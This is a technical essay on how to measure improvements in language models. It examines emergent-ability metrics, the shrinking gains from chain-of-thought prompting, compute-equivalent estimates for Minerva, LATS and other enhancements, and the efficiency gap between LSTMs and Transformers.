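They assume that a model's chance of getting a single token (a word fragment or a digit) right rises smoothly with model size. If an answer has L tokens, only fully correct answers count, and errors are independent, then accuracy is that chance raised to the power L. Suppose the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90% over three models. Accuracy on five-digit answers then rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden improvement, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

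Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition in two ways. Accuracy on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped at the largest model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by how many edits would correct them, performance rose smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on accuracy. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

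The same arithmetic could apply to a chain of reasoning. If a model must get all five steps of a problem right, a smooth improvement per step would produce a steep rise in the number of problems solved. This fits what Wei and colleagues found when they read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA. They judged 46% of them almost correct, apart from a calculation slip, a missing step or a similar error.

The argument about all-or-nothing scoring explains the steepness of a single curve better than it explains the gain from chain of thought. Researchers scored both prompts on whether the final number was right, and a GSM8K answer is short. All-or-nothing scoring of a long answer therefore cannot explain why PaLM at 540 billion parameters got 17.9% with standard prompting and 56.9% with chain of thought. The argument also differs from the interval test, because counting wrong digits adds information about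 partly correct answers, which transforming the accuracy figure cannot do.

Other researchers doubt that metrics explain most of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already tried partial-credit scores on three text-writing tasks, and the jumps remained. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the idea that the abilities "evaporate", citing tasks such as modular arithmetic where improvement is still abrupt.

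*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises one of the smooth replacements, the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. The score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower scores are better. Both models ignore the question. A smooth curve may therefore hide the point at which a model starts to tell right options from wrong ones.

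Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent, but their formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps. Their work is a good reason not to treat a sudden gain as proof of a sudden change inside the model. The gain may still be real, especially for a user who needs the whole answer to be right.

### Fitting curves to many models

Three PaLM models are too few to tell a jump from a steep but smooth curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided the cost of training a new series by using 77 existing models from 21 families. They worked in four steps:

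1. They collected each model's scores on standard benchmarks and reduced them to three combined capability scores, which captured about 97% of the variation. They left GSM8K out of this step so that they would not be predicting the test from itself.
2. They ran the models on GSM8K with ordinary examples, with chain of thought, and with chain of thought plus a vote over five solutions.
3. For each of the three conditions they fitted an S-shaped curve to the 47 weaker models, those with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.
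4. They compared the curves' predictions with the actual scores of the 30 stronger models.

The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well in all three conditions. Predictions from training compute or parameter count alone were less reliable, because some model families get much more capability from the same compute than others. Chain of thought had a much steeper trend than self-consistency, so stronger models gained more from writing steps than from voting over them. Self-consistency used only five solutions per vote in this experiment, compared with 40 in the original work, which may have made its gain smaller.

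The fitted formula is the logistic function of item response theory, with P in place of ability minus difficulty, where P is a weighted sum of the capability scores plus a constant. Ruan and colleagues also multiplied the function by a factor between 0.8 and 1, which came out as 1 in most of their experiments. When the factor is 1, the log-odds of a correct answer equal P. Within a family of models, P rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

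These assumptions determine much of the result before any data come in. Each prompt has a straight line in log-odds, so the log-odds gap between two prompts either stays constant or changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. If the line for chain of thought is steeper, the log-odds gain grows without limit, while the gain in points must peak and then decline, and the data determine only where it peaks.

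A straight line fits the PaLM results poorly. The log-odds gain rose by 1.58 from 8 to 62 billion parameters, but by only 0.41 from 62 to 540 billion, a slightly larger multiple. Three models are weak evidence, and at such low scores a few questions can noticeably change the log-odds. Still, the original data did not clearly support the assumption that the gain grew at a constant rate.

Ruan and colleagues used only base models, which are pre-trained but not trained further to follow instructions. Their curves therefore describe how the value of chain of thought changes as pre-training improves. The curves could not be used to predict what would happen once developers trained models to write out reasoning by default.

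### Why the gain faded

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three models of similar size on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B is a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B is another with better reasoning, and Mathstral-7B had special training in maths. They gave each model the problem alone, and then the problem with "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's response.

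| Model | Bare problem | With the phrase | Gain in points | Relative error reduction | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 43% | 0.75 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 14% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 20% | 0.25 |

With 7 billion parameters and no help from the prompt, Mathstral outscored PaLM with 540 billion parameters, chain of thought and a 40-way vote.

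A gain as small as 2.3 points could mean that the score has little room left to rise, that the model already reasons in steps without the prompt, or that steps have stopped helping. The log-odds column allows a rough check of the first possibility. If the phrase had raised every model's log-odds by 0.75, as it did Llama's, Mathstral would have gained about 8 points and Qwen about 6. The ceiling therefore explains only part of the fall from 14.1 points. (A few of GSM8K's own answers are wrong, which lowers the real maximum slightly.) This calculation relies on log-odds, and another measurement scale could make the three gains equal.

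The models' written answers suggest that some already have step-by-step reasoning built in. Pushkin and colleagues gave Mathstral and Llama a problem about mixing fruit drinks. Mathstral worked through numbered steps to the right answer, 15 litres, without being told to. Llama began with a wrong answer, 16 litres, reached 15 while explaining its answer, and then went back to 16. A prompt that asks for steps corrects Llama's habit of answering first, which Mathstral doesn't have. For a model like Mathstral, the baseline already includes the enhancement, so a small gain from the prompt is weak evidence about the value of the steps.

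Worked examples written by people, the original form of chain of thought, lowered scores in some cases. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with them, almost 10 points below its score on the bare problem, while Llama rose to as much as 80.3%. Because the effect has opposite directions in the two models, the difference holds on every measurement scale, and a score limit cannot produce a loss. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a strong model by making it imitate an unfamiliar style and answer format. Consistent with this, Mathstral lost almost nothing (83.6% at best) when the examples were its own earlier solutions.

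Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples still help when the prompt already asks the model to reason step by step. They first found a fault in widely used evaluation software, which took the last number in a response as the answer although the prompt told models to put the answer in a marked box. This lowered scores when the prompt had no examples, because the examples had mainly taught models to finish in the format the software expected. After the correction, strong models did as well or better without examples.

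The format can matter even more than that. In Pushkin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen scored 3.0% with one prompting method that used a single worked example when a simple rule extracted the answer, and 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state it.

Cheng and colleagues also provide better evidence that the fading gain is not only a score limit, because they used MATH, a harder test that leaves models more room to improve. There too, nearly all their ways of choosing examples scored below the prompt without examples. Examples did help some weaker models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the original Qwen-7B, but not Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. A newer model can therefore gain nothing from examples that still help an older model several times its size. If they had tested only one generation of models, the loss of benefit would have looked like an effect of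 size.

The change in gains also varies between developers. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) compared older and newer versions of three model families on 218 Python programming tasks. Structured prompts helped GPT-3.5 Turbo but were nearly useless or harmful for GPT-4o, whereas Qwen models continued to benefit substantially from worked examples. This difference would be hard to explain if the fading came only from model size or from a shared score limit.

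A score limit could explain the size of a gain from a checking prompt made by the company Humains. *Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested the prompt, which asks models to look for missing or wrong claims before answering questions about a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 88.3% to 93.3%. The paper reports that GPT-4o gained 11.8 points, to 85.3%, but its 73.5% baseline comes from a set of 500 questions and the enhanced score from only the first 100. GPT-4o's baseline on those 100 was 78%, so the gain was 7.3 points.

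The prompt gave Gemini, the stronger model, a smaller gain in points (5.0 against 7.3), but it removed a larger share of Gemini's errors (43% against 33%) and produced a larger log-odds gain (0.61 against 0.49). The apparent decline here comes from measuring the gain in points. With only 100 questions, though, 5 points is about five questions, and neither model's gain is precise enough to rank the two confidently.

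Telling a model to think step by step may hurt its performance if it already produces long reasoning before every answer. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, reports that chain-of-thought prompts significantly reduced the performance of such models on a range of cognitive psychology tasks. The prompts also hurt models without built-in reasoning, though less, so the type of task was part of the cause.

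Other evidence ties the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting to the task. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), Sprague and colleagues combined results from 20 benchmarks and found large gains on problems that need several steps or symbol manipulation, but often almost none on tests of knowledge or common sense. A model of any size can therefore show a small average gain on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds of question.

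### Whether models still need the steps

A chain-of-thought prompt can stop helping even when the model still needs to write out its steps. Comparing two prompts cannot reveal this if the model writes steps under both, so the test has to stop the model from writing them. Xin did this in October 2026, in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, with 25 open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

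Each problem starts with four letters in four boxes and lists 2 to 24 swaps. The model has to give the final arrangement. In one condition it writes the arrangement after every swap, and in another it has to answer immediately. There are 24 possible arrangements, so guessing is right about 4% of the time. Xin ran the models with any thinking mode switched off.

Without written steps, every capable model scored near 4% on problems with four or more swaps, whatever its size. With written steps, the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models' scores on problems with 24 swaps mostly rose with size: 3% at 0.6 billion parameters, 45% at 1.7 billion, 85% at 4 billion, 69% at 8 billion and almost 100% at 14 billion. Because the baselines are practically the same, the intervals between the models' scores without and with steps are nested. The growth in the gain between, for example, 1.7 and 14 billion parameters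 therefore holds on every measurement scale. This is stronger evidence than the PaLM results, because the PaLM baselines differed.

The larger models may be closer to solving four-swap problems internally, even though their scores tie with the smaller models' at the bottom. On problems with only two swaps, scores without written steps rose from 9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 58% at 14 billion.

Xin also tested whether the models use the steps they write, by replacing one arrangement in a partly written solution with a wrong one and letting the model continue. The final answer matched the altered step 16–18% of the time in the smallest Qwen3 models and 97–100% of the time in the 14-billion-parameter models. Part of the rise comes from ability, because a model that cannot follow the swaps cannot carry an error forward. Across all 25 models, the rate at which answers followed the altered step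 correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of the steps the models wrote. Among the capable models, the rate still rose with size when Xin counted only problems on which the model's own steps had been correct.

Earlier work by Lanham and colleagues found, by contrast, that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning. Their tests used ordinary tasks, and a large model may be able to answer many of these before it writes anything. The calculation in the box problems is too long to do without writing, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Xin concludes that checking a model's written reasoning for unsafe behaviour is more reliable on tasks of this kind.

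The benefit of writing out the steps therefore depends on how much a model can work out internally. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solves every problem when it writes the steps, which raises its score by about 96 points on problems with four or more swaps but only 42 on problems with two. If larger models learn to do four swaps internally, the gain will shrink there too. This would be a real loss of benefit that no change of measurement scale could undo, since the score with steps is already 100%.

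## Minerva and the first compute-equivalent estimates

The compute-equivalent gain lets researchers compare enhancements measured on different tests. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated it for more than a dozen enhancements, working entirely from scores that other researchers had published. Most of their estimates were above 5, and many were above 20.

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in these early estimates, so the individual figures matter little now. The method matters more, because Gundlach and colleagues still use it and its weak points are easy to see here.

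### Estimating the compute of a model that nobody trained

The calculation requires the training compute of an unenhanced model that scores as well as the enhanced one. Usually nobody has trained such a model, so Davidson and colleagues used two methods to estimate its compute.

The shortcut is to find a small model that, with the enhancement, outscores a larger model without it, preferably from the same family. The ratio of their training compute is then a lower bound on the gain. For WebGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models to use a web browser and added a step that picks the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, this raised the score of a 760-million-parameter model more than scaling up to 175 billion parameters did. The larger model took about 220 times as much training compute, so the gain was estimated at more than 220 times.

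The shortcut assumes only that unenhanced scores rise with compute, but it can produce only ratios between models that a developer has trained. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so comparisons within that family give ratios of about 8, 9 or 67. An enhancement equivalent to 10 times the compute and one equivalent to 60 times could both be reported as "more than 9". When several pairs of models qualified, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the highest ratio. That is sensible if the gain is the same at every model size, because the highest lower bound is the most informative. If the gain varies with size, keeping the highest ratio means reporting the gain at the size where the enhancement looks best.

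The second way is to fit a straight line to the scores of unenhanced models against the logarithm of training compute. Suppose the score rises by m points for every tenfold increase in compute, and the enhancement adds d points. Adding d points through compute alone would take d/m tenfold increases, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(d/m).

Davidson and colleagues applied this method to an improvement in training verifiers, the models that rate candidate solutions. The improvement added 8 points on a maths test, and a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. The slope is about 8.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the improvement was equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute (10^(8/8.7) ≈ 8). They recommend fitting the line to at least three model sizes, but here they had only two.

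### HotpotQA: a small error in the slope

They also had only two models for HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. The gain came from *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), which introduced the LATS scaffold. With LATS, a model tries several next steps, rates them and goes back to the most promising, for up to 50 attempts per question. GPT-3.5 scored 32% with ReAct, a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching, and 71% with the best version of LATS, a gain of 39 points.

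The slope came from *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 scored 22.4% and GPT-4 scored 37.2% on 500 HotpotQA questions after being given a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues rounded the difference to 15 points. They assumed GPT-4 used ten times GPT-3.5's training compute, a common outside estimate, since the figures are not public. The compute-equivalent gain was then 10^(39/15), or about 400. They called this very uncertain because it rested on two data points.

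The size of that uncertainty is easy to work out. The table below keeps the 39 points and changes only the slope.

| Points per tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7,900 |
| 15 | 400 |
| 20 | 90 |

All of these slopes are realistic. The standard errors that Chen and colleagues report for their two scores are consistent with a true difference of about 9 to 20 points. The slope also depends on the prompt, since the gap between the two models was 17.0 points with chain of thought and 10.6 with ReAct. The ReAct slope is arguably the right one, because the 39 points are a gain over ReAct, and it gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 4,800 times instead of 400.

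An error in the slope distorts large estimated gains more than small ones, because it changes the exponent. If the slope is 10% too low, a true gain of 5 comes out as 6, while a true gain of 400 comes out as about 770. The guess about GPT-4's compute matters just as much. If GPT-4 used 20 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the estimate of 400 becomes 2,400.

The 39-point gain is uncertain too. LATS built on ReAct alone scored 63%, and the 71% came from trying chain of thought first and switching to ReAct after a failure. Both scores come from only 100 questions. The test software also revealed whether each answer was right, so the model knew when to keep searching. That feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since the best of 50 ReAct attempts scored only 38%. But more pre-training would not give a model this information, so it is unclear which unenhanced model would match LATS.

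### A smaller gain with a larger factor

Dividing by the slope can also reverse a trend. Suppose an enhancement adds 10 points to a small model's score and 6 to a large one's. Tenfold compute adds 10 points for models like the small one but only 3 for models like the large one, because the curve has flattened. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(10/10) = 10 for the small model and 10^(6/3) = 100 for the large one.

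The enhancement adds fewer points to the large model, but its compute-equivalent gain is ten times as large. If the slope had stayed at 10, the gain would have fallen to about 4. The whole increase comes from extra compute adding fewer points at the larger scale.

Both figures can be correct, but they suit different purposes. A developer choosing between the enhancement and a larger training run should care that the enhancement now replaces 100 times the compute, because the larger run has become such a poor alternative. Someone who wants to know how much better the next model will be should look at the enhancement's gain in points, which has fallen from 10 to 6.

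### Minerva: 1,200,000 on one maths test and 6 on another

The most extreme estimates concern Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers and web pages that contain mathematics, preserving the mathematical symbols and formatting that ordinary data cleaning tends to strip out. They also used self-consistency, taking the majority vote among up to 256 solutions per problem.

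They tested it on four benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH are school maths tests, OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate science and maths problems from MIT courses, and MMLU-STEM has multiple-choice questions on science and technology.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to PaLM's scores on each test and estimated the combined gain from fine-tuning and voting. Their estimates, in the last column below, closely match those the fit gives for the model with 8 billion parameters.

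| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 8B with voting | PaLM's points per tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% | 25.4% | 4 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 12.5% | 3 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 33.0% | 56.5% | 28.4% | 29 | 6 |
| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 43.4% | 20 | 12 |

The two enhancements added almost the same number of points, 23.9 on MATH and 24.3 on GSM8K, but their compute-equivalent estimates differ by a factor of 200,000. Nearly all of that difference is because tenfold compute raised PaLM's score by about 4 points on MATH and about 29 on GSM8K.

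Davidson and colleagues wrote that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and concluded that a straight line probably described the real curve poorly. Taken literally, the MATH estimate means that a PaLM-style model would need roughly 2,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4 to get a quarter of the problems right.

The two believable estimates are for GSM8K and MMLU-STEM, where Minerva's score falls between those of two PaLM models. On GSM8K, Minerva's 28.4% lies between PaLM's scores at 8 and 62 billion parameters, so the gain must be below about 7 whatever the shape of the curve. On MMLU-STEM, its 43.4% lies between PaLM's scores at 62 and 540 billion. On MATH and OCWCourses, Minerva scored well above every PaLM model, so the estimates required extending the line far past the last data point. PaLM's scores on those tests were also below 10%, where a floor effect keeps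 the slope low.

The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated gain. Fitting an S-shaped curve (a straight line in log-odds) to the same PaLM scores gives a gain of about 1,000 on MATH and 200 on OCWCourses, but 11 on GSM8K and 13 on MMLU-STEM, not far from the original estimates. Even the figure of 1,000 is uncertain, because, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, the fit tends to make a test look harder than it is when most scores lie on the flat part of the S.

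The shortcut is more reliable for MATH. Minerva with 8 billion parameters scored 14.1% even without voting, against 8.8% for PaLM with 540 billion, so fine-tuning alone was equivalent to more than 67 times the compute. The same claim is weaker for OCWCourses, because Minerva's lead (7.7% against 7.1%) was about two problems out of 272.

Slope estimates can also be unstable on OCWCourses. PaLM gained 4.4 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters but only 1.2 points, about three problems, between 62 and 540 billion. Fine-tuning added 6.2 points to the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.0 to the 62-billion one. If we estimate each model's slope from the step to the next size, the compute-equivalent gain rises from 16 to almost 300,000, though the gain in points barely changes.

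The Minerva data cannot settle whether fine-tuning helps larger models less, because Lewkowycz and colleagues did not fine-tune the three model sizes equally. Fine-tuning raised GSM8K scores by 12.1 points at 8 billion parameters, 19.4 at 62 billion and only 2.3 at 540 billion. But it used 164 billion tokens for the smallest model, 109 billion for the middle one and 26 billion for the largest, which is 21%, 14% and 3% of the 780 billion tokens used to pre-train PaLM. The smaller gain at 540 billion parameters may therefore reflect less fine-tuning. The majority vote at that size also drew on fewer solutions.

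### Chain of thought in two model families

To estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, Davidson and colleagues first applied the shortcut to Wei and colleagues' PaLM results. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model with chain of thought outscored the 540-billion-parameter model without it, so the gain was about 9, the ratio of the two models' training compute. On a task of joining letters from several words, even the smallest PaLM with chain of thought beat the largest without it, a gain of more than 67.

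A straight line would have given a very different figure for GSM8K. With ordinary examples, PaLM's score rose by about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the 20.3 points that the 62-billion-parameter model gained from chain of thought would be equivalent to about 700 times the compute, and the 39.0 points that the 540-billion-parameter model gained would be equivalent to about 300,000 times. With a fixed slope, doubling the gain in points squares the compute factor.

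PaLM's slope on GSM8K is 7 with ordinary examples but 29 in the Minerva table, because the scores there already include chain of thought. The table also uses a different set of PaLM results, so the middle model scores 33.0% rather than the 29.9% that Wei and colleagues reported. An enhancement that steepens the curve lowers the compute-equivalent gain of any enhancement added after it. Minerva's 24.3-point gain on GSM8K is equivalent to using about 7 times as much compute with the steeper slope and about 2,600 times as much with the shallower one.

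Davidson and colleagues made a second set of estimates because they suspected that using PaLM had inflated the first. All three PaLM models were trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the largest one. With more text, the largest model would have scored higher, and the curve for unenhanced models would have been steeper. A curve that is too shallow overstates every compute-equivalent gain.

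The second set used *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), which plotted a different model family's scores on eight multiple-choice tests with and without chain of thought. Davidson and colleagues drew a line between the models with 52 and 175 billion parameters, assuming that both were trained on the same amount of text, and estimated the gain for the smaller model.

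| Test | Compute-equivalent gain of chain of thought |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7 |
| ARC (challenge) | 1.5 |
| ARC (easy) | 1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 1.2 |
| AQuA | 0.05 |

Seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.2 and 2, far below the estimate of 9 from PaLM. Undertraining is probably not the only reason, since most of these tests involve little maths or symbol manipulation, which is where chain of thought helps most.

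AQuA, a set of algebra problems, is the most mathematical test in the group but has the lowest estimate, 0.05. Chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, yet the estimate, taken literally, means that it was as harmful as removing 95% of the training compute. The estimate is below 1 because, without chain of thought, the 175-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 52-billion one, which made the slope negative. Davidson and colleagues called the figure meaningless.

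The formula breaks down in this way whenever the baseline is nearly flat. A gain of 10 points is equivalent to ten billion times the compute if the baseline rises 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, and to one ten-billionth of the compute if it falls 1 point. On a small test, a few different answers can change the slope from one to the other.

On the other seven tests, Davidson and colleagues saw no noticeable growth in the benefit of chain of thought between 52 and 175 billion parameters. On AQuA, they expected larger models to gain more. The second model family therefore provides little evidence, except on maths, that the benefit of chain of thought keeps growing with model size.

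### Whether many rough estimates add up to a good one

Davidson and colleagues listed most of these problems themselves. Besides noting flat baselines and undertrained models, they warned that researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. These researchers are also more likely to include a larger unenhanced model when the comparison favors their technique, and a compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated without such a model. Two of the 13 estimates also compared models from different families, whose training data and design differed.

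The highest figure in the paper's summary table, more than 3,900, is for InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human demonstrations and on human judgements of its answers. The paper multiplies two lower bounds, 30 and 130, to get this figure, and describes it as overly optimistic. The figure is based on how often human raters preferred the model's responses, which is what the training had optimised. InstructGPT gained nothing on many standard language tests.

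Davidson and colleagues argued that many uncertain estimates "can still be informative in aggregate". Researchers can identify the worst ones by experiment and correct or drop them, and the rest suggest that cheap enhancements give improvements that would otherwise take 10 to 100 times more pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues put the typical gain at 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks.

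Averaging helps if the errors are random, but flat baselines, undertrained large models, flattering benchmarks and the rule of keeping the highest ratio all inflate the estimates. Lower bounds bias them downward by an unknown amount. The two sets of estimates for chain of thought are the only direct check, and the second was several times smaller. The estimates are good evidence that an enhancement can replace a large amount of training compute on a test that suits it, but much weaker evidence about a typical task.

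### SaferAI's attempt to add up the gains

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the estimates of Davidson and colleagues. They were working for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, and wanted to forecast how much a leaked or openly released model would improve as people invented new enhancements for it.

They needed a single gain for an imaginary "average task", so they used their judgement to lower the published estimates. They settled on 20 for LATS, which had a gain of about 20 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and about 400 on HotpotQA, or about 1,800 if the baseline was GPT-3.5 without ReAct.

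They then had to combine the enhancements. Multiplying the gains would assume that each enhancement works as well on top of the others as it does alone. Instead, they ranked the five categories of enhancement from highest gain to lowest, raised the gains to the powers 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and multiplied the results. They chose the constant 0.6 by intuition. Their latest totals for the categories were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Multiplying these gives about 860 million, and their formula gives about 45,000. The formula would give about 1,200 with a constant of 0.3 and about 2.4 million with 0.8.

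In the resulting trend, the combined gain grew tenfold per year, or anywhere from 4-fold to 40-fold with other constants that they considered defensible. They asked readers not to take the trend too seriously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a much lower figure, an informal estimate by Anthropic that efficiency grows threefold per year. It multiplies this by growth of more than tenfold per year in the effective compute of pre-training, for a combined rate of about thirtyfold. Multiplying the two rates assumes that enhancements are worth as much on each new, larger model as on the last.

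Lifland and colleagues concluded that the compute-equivalent gain "has serious flaws". They shared the worry about flat baselines and added that a test on which larger models do worse could give an infinite value. They called Minerva's result on MATH unrepresentative of other benchmarks, and doubted that a future GPT-6 without internet access could beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting on the internet.

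Their other objection concerns large factors in general. A developer with 10,000 times more compute would also change the data, the design and the training method, so it is unclear which of those changes the hypothetical unenhanced model may include. The measure works best for small gains, where this ambiguity hardly matters, and a gain of 1,200,000 is far from small.

Lifland and colleagues tentatively recommended that future work focus on trends in raw performance, and planned experiments that would apply combinations of enhancements to a fixed set of models. Using raw performance would remove the slope from the calculation and the need to guess the compute of a model that nobody has trained. But raw scores bring back the floor and ceiling effects that the compute-equivalent gain was partly meant to avoid. On MATH, PaLM's rise from 1.5% to 8.8% looks small in percentage points, although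 it multiplied the number of problems solved almost sixfold.

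## From LSTMs to Transformers: a gain that rises with compute

Much of the trouble with the Minerva estimates came from test scores that hardly changed as PaLM grew. Prediction loss, which pre-training drives down, keeps changing at every model size. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a 1-in-200 chance would have a loss of 5.3, and one that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

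Loss has a floor, which researchers call the irreducible loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly. It has no ceiling like the 100% on a test.

Gundlach and colleagues used loss to compare the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a memory of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can look back at earlier tokens directly. The switch is a change to the training algorithm, not an enhancement, because it requires pre-training a new model from scratch. But the compute-equivalent gain works the same way for both kinds of change, and here the researchers could train LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same text.

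### The experiment

They wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made language models about 22,000 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models on public web text, in stretches of 128 tokens, and compared four configurations:

- The Modern Transformer uses today's common components and has 1.6 to 29 million parameters.
- The Retro Transformer is the same model with four components put back to roughly their 2017 form: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule.
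- The Kaplan Transformer exists only on paper. It is the Retro Transformer with a calculated penalty for an older, less efficient way of dividing compute between parameters and training text.
- The LSTM has one layer and 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters.

The researchers worked to improve the LSTM because a weak one would have exaggerated the Transformer's lead. One-layer LSTMs beat two-layer ones at every size they tried. Removing dropout, a safeguard against memorising small datasets, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each design across eleven sizes.

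For each design, the analysis subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, kept the best loss reached at each amount of compute, and fitted a power law from 10^16 arithmetic operations upwards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Modern Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above this floor (5.3 in total), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it (4.4 in total). At the compute typical of 2017 models, the fitted lines give a factor of about 77.

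By contrast, the gap between the Modern and Retro Transformers stayed almost the same at every size. So did the gap between Transformers trained with two different optimizers, the rules that update a model's parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues also removed components one at a time from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer arrangement of the normalisation gave a gain equivalent to 1.87 times the compute, the better optimizer 1.67, rotary position encoding 1.44 and the newer activation function 1.17. Multiplying the individual gains together, along with the gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, gives a predicted factor of 21.7 for the Modern Transformer over the LSTM, but the measured factor was 7.9. The four components that separate the Modern from the Retro Transformer had a predicted combined gain of 3.55, while the fitted lines gave 1.33.

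Their explanation is that the components work well together, so removing one from a modern design does more damage than removing them all at once. But the size of the shortfall depends on whether it is estimated from the fitted lines or from individual training curves, which give 2.7 for the four components and 5.9 for the full step from the LSTM.

### Why the gain grows

Suppose an LSTM trained with compute C has a loss above the floor of a·C^(−α), and a Transformer has b·C^(−β). Let f be the factor by which the Transformer can cut compute and still match the LSTM. Then

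b·(C/f)^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α equals β, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every amount of compute. If β is larger, the gain grows without limit as compute increases.

The fitted values are a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the Modern Transformer. The gain over the LSTM therefore grows as C^0.28, or 1.9-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. For the Retro Transformer, α is 0.089, so the gain grows as C^0.04, or only about 10% per tenfold increase. Over seven tenfold increases, the gain over the LSTM grows 90-fold, while the gain over the Retro Transformer roughly doubles.

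This f is the compute saved in matching the old model's loss. Measured at the improved model's loss instead, as Davidson and colleagues did, the gain is the extra compute that the old method would need:

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

The two factors can differ a great deal when the exponents differ, as the fitted constants show. (The constants are rounded, so they reproduce the measured 7.9 and 29 only approximately, as 6.8 and 25.)

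| Compute C | LSTM loss above floor | Transformer loss above floor | Difference | Compute saved, f | Extra compute needed, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 7.1 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 1.83 | 0.64 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 93 | 540 |
| 10^23 | 1.14 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 650 | 7,900 |

A Transformer could match the loss of an LSTM trained with 10^18 operations using 1/26 of the compute. An LSTM would need 91 times the compute to match the loss of a Transformer trained with 10^18 operations. The factor of 91 is usually the relevant one for forecasts, because existing models are Transformers.

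The claim that the gain rises refers to the gain measured in compute. Unlike either factor, the difference in loss grows at first, peaks around 10^18 to 10^19 operations, and then shrinks, so the Transformer's lead in loss is smaller at 10^23 than at 10^16. The loss intervals at 10^16 and 10^18 do not overlap, so by the interval test the choice of measurement scale could make either of those two gains the larger one.

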